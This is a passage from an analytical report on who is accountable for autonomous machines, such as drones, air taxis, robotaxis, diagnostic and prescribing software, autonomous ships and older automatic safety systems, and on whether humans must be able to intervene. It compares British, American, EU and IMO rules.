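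Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal's publication on 7 August 2025 to issue a final rule, which set a deadline of 7 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported on 3 December 2026 that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reported that the Transportation Department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, told an industry audience in July that the final rule would closely follow what was already public. He attributed part of the delay to the department's wish to avoid committing itself to particular technologies.

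### Who has to give way

A pilot's most urgent duty is to see other aircraft and avoid them. The proposed Part 108 would move some of this duty to the pilots of the other aircraft. A crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to give way to a drone. AVweb lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, for busy Class B and C airspace, and for flights over the most densely populated areas.

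The drone would have to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B or C airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Over farmland outside that airspace, a glider pilot without a transmitter would have to avoid a drone that is not required to be able to detect her. She might not see it, since small drones are hard to spot from another aircraft.

Small airfields pose a harder problem. A light aircraft taking off from one would have priority over the drone even if the aircraft broadcasts nothing, but outside the busiest airspace the drone would not be required to carry equipment to detect it. The operator would have to solve the problem beforehand, for instance by routing its drones well clear of the airfield.

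Drone manufacturers say that detecting every aircraft is technically unrealistic and that more crewed aircraft should carry transmitters. Private pilots' organisations reply that many older aircraft cannot reasonably carry them, and that newcomers to the airspace should be responsible for avoiding collisions. CSIS thinks the proposal is wrong to use population density as its measure, because density indicates how many people a falling drone might hit but not how likely the drone is to meet another aircraft. Some sparsely populated areas have a lot of low-flying traffic. CSIS would require drones to detect aircraft that are not transmitting wherever there is a meaningful risk of meeting one, and would encourage transmitters as an additional safeguard.

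That is the better allocation because the drone company chooses the route, the equipment and the time of the flight, and earns money from the risk. The glider pilot may not know that the route exists. If she has to give way to a drone she cannot see, she could be legally at fault in a collision for failing a duty she had no practical way to perform. The Law Commission wants to correct the same mistake in Britain.

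### What the operator would answer for

Recommendation 25 calls for a drone that avoids "any risk" of collision. No aircraft could comply with this literally, because every flight near other traffic carries some risk. To hold an operator accountable, a regulator needs a standard that the operator can meet and an inspector can check.

Aviation has performance standards for navigation. On a route designated RNP 1, for example, an aircraft must stay within one nautical mile of its intended path for at least 95% of the flight. NASA researchers want a similar standard for keeping aircraft apart, which they call Required Conflict Management Performance. Under Lacher and colleagues' proposal for automated self-separation, this standard would set the level of performance an operator is accountable for.

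After a near miss, investigators ask whether the pilot kept a proper lookout, but under such a standard for automated separation they would ask whether the operator's whole system was performing as well as required. One near miss might not be enough to answer that. The regulator would need records of all the company's flights, including uneventful ones, so compulsory recorders would be useful long before any accident.

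A performance standard can also spread responsibility across too many parties unless it covers everything that keeps aircraft apart. A drone may turn away correctly from every aircraft in its traffic data and still hit one because the data arrived late. The operator has a reason to check its data supplier if it has to answer for the collision, but not if it only has to show that the drone's software works.

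European regulators are behind the Law Commission on this point, as EASA still lists who remains responsible under advanced automation as an open question. Having no pilot also affects how people can use the explanations that EASA wants from AI systems. A pilot can act on a warning that a reading is uncertain, but on an air taxi without a pilot, the warning helps during the flight only if the software responds to it, perhaps by choosing a landing site with more room. People can still use the explanation after the flight.

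### Rules that depend on a pilot's judgement

The rules of the air tell pilots how to behave around one another. Some are easy to automate. Minimum heights are set in metres or feet, and sensors can check for ice on the wings or whether enough fuel remains to reach a safe landing place. The basic rules on right of way are also simple. Two aircraft that meet head-on both turn right, and when two paths cross, the aircraft with the other on its right gives way.

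There are exceptions. Powered aircraft give way to airships, airships to gliders and balloons, and gliders to balloons. Powered aircraft also give way to anything towing another object. An aircraft must give way to another if it is aware that the other has trouble manoeuvring. An engineer can program this order of priority, but the program is useful only if the drone can recognise a balloon, a tow rope or a struggling aircraft. A human pilot might notice a light aircraft wobbling and guess that something is wrong.

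Other rules assume a human pilot who can speak to controllers by radio in set phrases and understand hand signals from people on the ground. Automating these duties requires another means of communication, such as digital messages, more than it requires judgement. That means new equipment both in the aircraft and on the ground.

The hardest rule to transfer is the one that lets a pilot break the others when this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". To automate it, programmers would have to foresee when it would apply and turn a pilot's discretion and value judgements into code. The 2024 consultation paper for *Aviation Autonomy* illustrates the problem with two emergencies.

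In 2009 birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549. The pilot landed on the Hudson River instead of trying to return to the airport, and American investigators concluded that his choice had offered the best chance of survival. In 2010 the engine of a light aircraft failed over Derbyshire, and its occupants came down in the River Derwent. British investigators thought a field just beyond the river would have been safer.

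The European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations campaign to keep at least two pilots in the cockpit of every airliner, so they would not accept an airliner with none. They have an obvious interest in pilots' jobs, but their argument does not depend on it. They can fairly cite the Hudson landing, in which the pilot had to give up on reaching a runway and land on the river, a choice that would be disastrous on a normal flight.

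The Derwent landing weakens the argument without refuting it. Human judgement under pressure can be poor, and software with an accurate map might have picked the field. Software might also have picked the Hudson, if its designers had included rivers among the possible landing places. Both cases show that somebody has to choose among bad options, though neither shows that people always choose better than machines. With full autonomy, the designers make much of that choice months or years earlier, without seeing the emergency itself.

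The Commission asked in 2024 whether autonomous aircraft should be free to depart from the rules in an emergency or should follow a comprehensive set of emergency rules. An aircraft with that freedom can do what a good pilot would do, but its behaviour is harder to predict and approve. Detailed rules are easier to check, but will sometimes force a bad outcome that a person would have avoided. The public may be divided on the answer. When the Law Commissions earlier asked whether a self-driving car should be able to mount the pavement to avoid an accident, only 52% of respondents said yes.

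The final report does not choose between the two. Recommendation 28 proposes a forum in which regulators, companies and other airspace users would work out how the rules of the air should apply to uncrewed aircraft. The forum could advise the government but could not change the law. It is a reasonable way to collect experience, and a regulator could meanwhile approve flights where the difficult choices rarely arise, such as those in a drone corridor over open fields. But collecting experience would be a poor reason to approve an air taxi over a city, where those choices could arise on any flight.

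Applying the present rules for operators unchanged would leave another gap. The Commission wants the operators of remotely piloted passenger aircraft to have procedures for any "reasonably foreseeable" emergency. Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations* quotes its decision not to extend this duty to emergencies that nobody could foresee. That is fair while a remote pilot can deal with the unexpected. Without that pilot, the operator would have no duty to prepare for such an emergency, and nobody would be able to respond to it. The FAA's definition of autonomous automation avoids this gap by requiring appropriate behaviour in all possible conditions, but no engineer can list them all. If the air taxi meets an unlisted one, the operator can explain why it thought the flight was safe enough to launch, but it cannot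 identify anyone who assessed the situation and decided what to do.

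## What do the rules for roads, medicine and ships require?

Pilotless air taxis are still being planned, but driverless taxis already carry passengers in many American cities, and software in Utah renews prescriptions without a doctor. Regulators of roads, medicine and ships have had to decide who is accountable for such systems, to whom and for what, and whether a person must be able to intervene.

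### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines autonomy more loosely than British aviation law does. Under the Act, a car travels "autonomously" if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car can therefore be travelling autonomously even if someone behind the wheel could take over but is reading a novel. Under aviation law, an aircraft still counts as remotely piloted when its remote pilot isn't monitoring it, because the pilot is able to intervene.

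The transport secretary must authorise each car or type of car, and the authorisation must state where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself. Every authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", an organisation with general responsibility for ensuring that the car keeps driving safely and legally. The entity must be of good repute and financially sound, and is listed in a public register.

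Some of these cars will need a user-in-charge, the Act's term for a person inside who can take over. Others will travel empty or carry only passengers. Those journeys need a second organisation, a licensed operator, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the way. The explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* compare this role to a bus operator's, since the company has to know where its vehicles are and keep them maintained and insured. The self-driving entity is responsible if a driverless taxi runs a red light because its software misread the signal, while the operator is responsible if the taxi breaks down in a tunnel and nobody in the control room notices.

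The Act makes it harder for the self-driving entity and the operator to blame each other. The regulator may not penalise the entity for a traffic offence that the operator's failure *wholly* caused, so an entity whose software contributed to the offence can't avoid a penalty by blaming the operator.

The Act does not itself require the operator to be able to steer or stop the taxi remotely, though ministers could add that in regulations. Under a separate British law of 2018, the insurer pays compensation when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

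### The person in the driver's seat

The Law Commission left open who should be responsible after an air taxi prompts a remote pilot to take over but before she does. For cars, the UK Parliament answered this question by giving the user-in-charge immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The immunity continues while the car is prompting her to take over. The car must give her enough time to prepare and must keep driving safely until that time runs out.

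Suppose the car gives the user-in-charge ten seconds to take over and hits a cyclist after six. She has committed no driving offence. After ten seconds she is liable as any driver would be, even if she is still reaching for the wheel. But the car's authorisation requires it to cope safely if she doesn't respond, and she remains immune if the accident happened because it failed to do so. She also has some protection if something had already gone wrong before she took over. If the car has turned the wrong way into a one-way street, she is not guilty of that offence as long as she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver would.

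Parliament has relieved her only of responsibility for driving that she isn't doing. She must still be fit to drive throughout the journey, and she keeps the duties unrelated to steering, such as securing the load and making sure that children wear seat belts.

An air taxi could not copy all of this, because it cannot simply stop if the pilot has fallen asleep. Its software would need to be able to finish the flight alone. Otherwise, the transfer of responsibility would depend on the pilot waking up.

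### What a careful driver would do

The Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads must be safer with them than without. The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

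It is also ambiguous. A fleet could have far fewer crashes than careful drivers do and still make mistakes no careful driver would make, such as driving past warning signs into a building site. The draft statement covers both kinds of failure without ranking them. One of its ten principles requires cars to obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks, and another calls for better road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group (National Law Review, *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*, 2026). Simpson and Müller likewise objected to saving most people by endangering a few.

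The UK government decided that explainability did not need a separate principle, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. An injured cyclist who wants to know why a car hit her will depend more on the car's records and the regulator's powers. The transport secretary can demand documents from the companies and summon their staff for interview, including staff abroad. Separate inspectors can investigate without assigning blame, as aviation investigators do.

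None of this is fully in operation yet. The transport secretary cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles, and the consultation on the draft closed only on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reported later that month that the industry expected wider deployment from 2027.

As an interim measure, companies have been able to apply since 15 May 2026 for permits to trial passenger services with or without a safety driver. In London they also need consent from Transport for London, the city's transport authority. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would apply in London. It also heard no convincing plan for a passenger who is assaulted or falls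 ill, a problem that pilotless air taxis share.

On 3 September, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in cars licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles, not under the new permit. A human driver therefore has to sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible for the whole trip (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). At that point no company had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London.

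### American permits and recalls

The United States has no national licence for driverless cars. States decide whether the cars may carry passengers on their roads, and the federal government regulates how manufacturers build them. Manufacturers themselves certify that a vehicle meets federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can then investigate defects and require a recall, so its scrutiny often begins after a vehicle is in use. The agency opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the robotaxi's launch in Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The federal government is also drafting rules on how autonomous vehicles must behave on the road, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July.

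The same car can therefore be legal in one city and illegal in another. Washington, D.C. allows only tests with a safety driver at the wheel. Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026) describes a proposal to allow limited passenger services there, with at most 800 vehicles across all companies.

California grants permission for autonomous vehicles in stages. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy its vehicles. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to Fredly (2026) in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

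California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rewrote its rules in April 2026, partly to settle whom the police should deal with when a car has no driver. Since 1 July, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notice is not a fine. In an interview for ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said this mattered little, because a ticket for a few hundred dollars means nothing to a big company and a public score might motivate it just as well.

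Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and local officials can set electronic boundaries to keep the cars out of an emergency area. A fire officer could therefore keep a robotaxi out of the street, though the officer could do nothing about Wednesday's drone. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the rules also set qualifications for remote drivers and assistants. A driverless trip can go ahead even if none of these people can steer the car.

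### Waymo loses the freeway

The new rules also let the DMV restrict where, how fast and in what weather a fleet may drive. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, from every freeway in California. On 5 November three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone south of San Francisco, and the next day another had tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

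State and federal regulators had both dealt with the problem before. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after its software repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. The company's recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering them (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo changed its software and returned to the freeways, but its cars drove into construction zones again. After the November order, Waymo suspended freeway rides in every state where it offered them, although the DMV has no authority outside California.

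The DMV was right to act, even though the incursions that led to the order hurt nobody and Waymo cites a much lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers have. A worker repairing a closed lane gains little from fewer collisions elsewhere in the city, and a car that ignores the cones exposes her to a danger that the closure should have removed. The DMV tightened the operating limits around the situation the cars had failed to handle, so it did not have to ban the whole service, and Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets.

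The case also shows a weakness in relying on correcting problems after they occur. A recall obliges a company to offer a remedy but does not prove that the remedy works. This time the DMV will not let Waymo return without evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

### What Cruise left out

A regulator can do none of this unless it knows what happened, and after a driverless crash the company holds most of the evidence. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, according to Local News Matters' *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report about driverless car* (2024). It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than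 20 feet.

The car pulled over, an ordinary fallback meant to make things safer, but doing so further injured the woman it had just run over. A human driver would have had every reason to get out and look before moving the car.

Engineers could correct that failure, but the criminal case arose because Cruise's report to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. In November 2024, the company admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case. Cruise also had to send the prosecutors annual reports and help with further investigations (Courthouse News, *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*).

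Losing its driverless permits mattered more to Cruise than the fine, which was trivial for a subsidiary of General Motors. The California DMV had suspended the permits within weeks of the crash, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The explanatory notes to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act had already identified gaps in the offences of fraud and corporate manslaughter and in health and safety law that might let this kind of conduct go unpunished. The Act therefore makes it a crime for a company to give the regulator false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information it has a duty to provide. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident,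 and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

If these rules had applied to Cruise, the longer sentence would not have applied to the woman's injuries, because the false report came after them. It could have applied if another Cruise taxi had later dragged someone else in the same way.

A company cannot go to prison, so ministers may require it to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information. If the company commits the offence, so does that person, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. Under the Act, the nominee must consent but need not hold a senior post. A self-driving company might therefore nominate someone who cannot make its engineers disclose anything, whereas an airline's accountable manager must control the money that safety depends on. Senior managers are also guilty if they consent to the offence or connive in it, which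 gives them less reason to nominate a junior colleague to take the blame for them.

### An eye examination without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it had allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's eyes and send the pictures to the software. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software returns one of two results: the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or she does not and should come back in 12 months.

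Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested a system that detects diabetic retinopathy on 900 people with diabetes who had no history of retinopathy. They recruited participants at ten primary care sites, where staff would use the system, and compared its results with those of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin that worked from more detailed images. Before the trial, they set the performance threshold the system had to beat.

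| Measure | What it means | Minimum set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease whom the system flagged | 85% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | Share of people without it whom the system cleared | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The system also produced a usable result for 96.1% of patients, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Artificial Intelligence*. At these rates, a clinic that screened 1,000 people with usable pictures, 200 of whom had the disease, would miss about 26 cases and raise about 74 false alarms.

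People are much more likely to correct a false alarm than a missed case. An eye specialist examines everyone the system refers, so the 74 healthy patients face some inconvenience and worry. The 26 patients whose disease it missed go home with a negative result and may not have their eyes examined again for a year. The disease usually progresses slowly enough for a later examination to help, which is a good reason not to require a specialist to approve each result. The same error rate would be intolerable in software that lands an aircraft.

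The developer is responsible to the FDA for ensuring that the device works as authorised in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the disease it detects. The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, has said that it also accepts liability for the device's diagnoses. In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted the position that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance for it. This is fair to family doctors, who use the device because they cannot read the images themselves. They still have to take adequate photographs and make sure that referred patients get appointments.

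But a developer's promise is weaker than a law, because the patient depends on the company's contracts, insurance and continued existence. An airline passenger, by contrast, has a claim under a treaty.

### Utah's disappearing doctor

Utah has gone further by letting software decide whether to continue a patient's treatment. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement that temporarily exempts a company from certain rules if the company accepts conditions. The conditions can include compensation for users and civil fines, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions under such an agreement since January 2026. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will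 See You Now*.

In April Utah's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter strongly recommending that the Doctronic programme be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The dispute was partly about whom a prescriber answers to. A doctor who prescribes carelessly can lose her licence, but Doctronic's software has no licence, and the company operates under an agreement with another part of the state government. The Department of Commerce describes these agreements as a way to gather evidence over 12 months and stresses that they do not endorse the technology.

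The programme continued, and on 5 October Utah began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues *new* prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported that month how the physician's role shrinks:

| Patients | What the physician does | Can she prevent a bad prescription? |
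|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | No, but she can correct it |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Only by noticing a pattern |

The physician's responsibility ought to shrink with her role. She can answer for the first 100 prescriptions as any doctor would, but it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the 600th if it wasn't in her sample. After the first 100, the company has to answer for individual prescriptions, and the physician for whether she sampled properly.

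Reviewing the first 250 renewals is enough to expose a common error but not a rare one. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, there is about a 78% chance that the first 250 will not include one. The later review of a 10% sample would miss about nine in ten such mistakes. The programme covers only medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed, as Hooper Lundy notes, and that limit probably protects patients more than the review does. A patient who doubts a renewal can also ask a doctor before taking the medicine, a form of control that the family under the drone did not have.

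### A master who is not on the ship

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) explains that these ships must be as safe as conventional ones. Every ship must still have a master, or captain. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports that the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board.

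Under the code, the crew, on board or remote, should also be able to understand what the system is doing and override it if necessary, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first-ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026). A ship that nobody could reach for a whole voyage, like Wednesday's drone, would not meet that expectation.

Leite Neves da Luz observes in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that shipping law has always tied the master's authority to the bridge, and that the MASS Code moves it to a control room on land. The master answers mainly to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. The code leaves civil and criminal liability to other laws.

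Keeping the master makes sense at sea because a large cargo ship is valuable enough to justify a qualified person's attention and moves slowly enough for her to think before she intervenes. But if the satellite link fails in mid-ocean, the master is still responsible for a ship she cannot see or steer. The Law Commission thought it inappropriate to place such a burden on the supervisor of an air taxi. The burden is fair at sea only if "overall responsibility" is limited to what the master could affect, such as the planned route, the choice of fallback and her response once the link returns. If a court read the phrase to include every turn the ship made during the outage, it could blame her for movements she had no way to control.

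The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not yet mandatory. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) gives 2028 as the earliest date it could become so. That looks optimistic, since IMO's 2025 timetable scheduled work on a mandatory version to begin only in 2028 and the version to enter into force in 2032. Until the code becomes mandatory, each flag state can decide how much of it to apply.

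### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union has written a duty of human oversight that cuts across these fields. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- stay alert to the temptation to trust it too much;
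- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Read literally, the last item would rule out Wednesday's drone, but the qualification about proportion makes that arguable. An emergency stop that dropped a drone onto a street would protect nobody. For an eye test, a clinic could meet the duty by letting a doctor refer a patient with worrying symptoms despite a negative result, without a specialist checking every picture.

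An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, gives companies more time to prepare for the EU's duties for high-risk systems, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay also gives Europe's standards bodies time to write the technical standards that companies will follow.

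Neither date determines when the duty will apply to aircraft, because Article 14 does not directly bind manufacturers in aviation, cars, railways or ship equipment. The Act instead obliges the European Commission to take its requirements into account when making new rules for AI in aviation safety components. Article 14 will therefore affect drone manufacturers only once the Commission adopts aviation rules such as those EASA has proposed. Taking requirements into account is also a weaker obligation than applying them, so EASA could approve a flight that nobody can interrupt if it gave good reasons why interruption would not make the flight safer.

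### Where the rules agree and where they differ

| Field | Who mainly answers | To whom | For what | Must a person be able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cars with no user-in-charge | Self-driving entity and operator | Transport secretary | Safe and legal driving, response to problems, honest reporting | Not under the Act itself |
| Californian robotaxis | Manufacturer | State DMV, and NHTSA for defects | Keeping to the permit, correcting defects, honest reporting | Staff must be reachable, but nobody has to be able to steer |
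| Autonomous eye diagnosis | Developer | FDA | Accuracy within the authorised use | No |
| Utah's prescription renewals | Company | State government | Keeping to its agreement | Only for the first 250 renewals in each class of drug |
| Ships under the IMO code | Master | Flag state | The ship's overall safety | Yes |

In almost every row, an organisation answers to a public body that gave permission beforehand and can restrict or withdraw it. The permission covers stated conditions, such as city streets or medicines that a patient already takes. Nobody in these fields has made the machine itself answerable. Lawmakers have tended to release individuals from responsibility for what they cannot control, as Britain did for the user-in-charge, and to expect more candour from companies.

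The ship's master is the main exception, and the time available justifies much of the difference. A master can often consider a warning for several minutes before the ship has to turn, while a remote driver might have a second before a taxi reaches a child. Requiring an override adds protection on the ship, but on the taxi it could make someone legally responsible who cannot act in time. A specialist can correct the eye test's result after the machine has finished, without having watched it work.

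Other differences are harder to justify. A British cyclist can claim from an insurer by law, so a patient should not have to rely on a developer's promise for compensation. It is also hard to see why Britain should have a specific prison sentence for giving a regulator false safety information about a car if the only penalty for doing the same about prescribing software is whatever the company agreed to.

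The parcel drone most closely resembles the British taxi with nobody in charge. The drone's operator could hold a licence, keep to approved limits and face prosecution for hiding a near miss. But the taxi's operator also has a duty to respond to problems during the journey, and on Wednesday the drone company can do little more than telephone the people below. To meet that duty usefully, the company would have to restore some kind of link, even if it could only use it to command the drone to land.

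## Where are machines already trusted to act alone, and why?

British robotaxis and Utah's prescription software are too new to have much of a record. Several older machines do dangerous jobs in which nobody can step in, or at least not quickly enough to matter. People accept them, sometimes after fatal failures, and the details of each case show what that acceptance depends on.

### Airbags

When a car hits a wall, its airbag has a few hundredths of a second to fire. A small computer measures how sharply the car is slowing and fires the airbag if the crash is severe enough. No driver could do this job, so airbags replaced nobody, and Shneiderman groups them with pacemakers for that reason. People still have prior control, which means defining and limiting the machine's authority, as the National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) describes it. An airbag has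 one possible action, and engineers set the threshold for it years before the crash.

American carmakers certify airbags themselves, like the rest of the car. The road safety regulator estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives in the United States by 2017. Airbags also killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children or small adults sitting too close. Giving the driver a veto would not have helped these people. Regulators instead changed the standard so that airbags inflate less violently and take account of who is in the seat.

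Later, airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata decayed in heat and humidity and burst, firing metal fragments at drivers and passengers. The defect killed more than two dozen people in the United States, and carmakers had to recall tens of millions of inflators. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud and went bankrupt, leaving the carmakers to continue the replacements.

### Driverless metros

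Lille, in northern France, opened a driverless metro in 1983, and Paris finished converting its oldest line to driverless trains in 2012. Software sets each train's speed, keeps it a safe distance from the train in front, stops it at the platform and works the doors. Before a line opens, its builders must convince a railway safety authority that it is safe, and they build the equipment that keeps trains apart to the strictest level in the railway standards. The metro company answers to that authority and to the city, and compensates injured passengers.

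A driverless metro is not fully autonomous, because staff in a control room can stop a train or cut its power. But no one watches the track ahead, and if a passenger falls in front of a train, the control room will usually learn of it too late. Cities have dealt with this mainly by changing the surroundings. Tunnels and fences keep people off the line, and many stations have platform doors that open only when a train is there.

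Serious accidents have been rare, but in June 2019 a driverless train at a terminus in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction. It hit the buffers within seconds, before anyone could stop it, injuring more than a dozen people. A wire that carried the direction signal to the motors had broken, so the motors kept their previous setting, and nothing in the control system checked which way they would turn. The company put drivers back on its trains for about three months while engineers corrected the design.

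### Rockets that destroy themselves

A rocket that veers off course can threaten a town within a minute or two. For decades, a safety officer on the ground tracked each rocket by radar and sent a radio command to destroy it if it strayed. Many rockets now carry an autonomous flight termination system instead. SpaceX's Falcon 9 first relied on one in February 2017 and has flown hundreds of times since.

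Before each launch, safety specialists program the onboard computers with boundaries that the rocket must not cross. During the flight, the computers use satellite signals and motion sensors to track the rocket's position and speed and predict where the wreckage would land. They fire the destruct charges if the rocket crosses a boundary, and usually also if they lose reliable data for too long. This period lasts about nine minutes, until the rocket reaches orbit.

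The National Research Council thought it unlikely that anyone would design an unmanned aircraft that did not allow human intervention. A rocket that relies only on an autonomous termination system comes close to such a design when deciding whether to destroy itself, because it has no receiver through which an officer could order or forbid its destruction.

Unlike the airbag, this system replaced people who were doing the job reasonably well. But those people depended on a data link to equipment on the ground, which an onboard system does not need. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron because they had lost its tracking data. The rocket was working properly, but a contractor had set up the ground equipment incorrectly.

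A termination system can also fail to destroy a rocket quickly. When SpaceX's first full Starship lost control in April 2023, the system fired its charges, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. The FAA, which licenses American commercial launches, required 63 corrective actions from SpaceX, and Starship did not fly again for seven months. Launch companies must also carry insurance for harm to the public, and an international treaty makes the launching country strictly liable for damage on the ground.

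### The F-16 that pulls itself up

Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots, according to Air Force Magazine. Some pilots black out in a hard turn, and others lose track of which way is up. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* records 34 such crashes in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Engineers had fitted six different warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Pilots who had blacked out could not respond to a warning, and others ignored or switched off systems that warned them too early.

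The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service since 2014, can take control of an aircraft from the pilot. It tracks the aircraft's position on a digital map of the terrain and constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at that moment. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and hands control back.

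The designers chose when the system should act by having pilots dive at the ground from many angles. The pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so the system waits until a pilot would have only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left to react, which is too late for a pilot to save the aircraft unaided but not for a computer.

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source version for other aircraft, gives the design rules in order of priority:

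1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with normal flying.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The system's main job is its lowest priority. If the system cannot verify the data from its orientation sensors, it switches itself off, even though the aircraft may then crash. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX had no such rule and acted on data from one faulty sensor.

An F-16 pilot has the formal power to intervene, since he can disable the system or pull harder than it does, as the first pilot it saved did. But that power is of little use when he has half a second to act, and of no use if he has blacked out.

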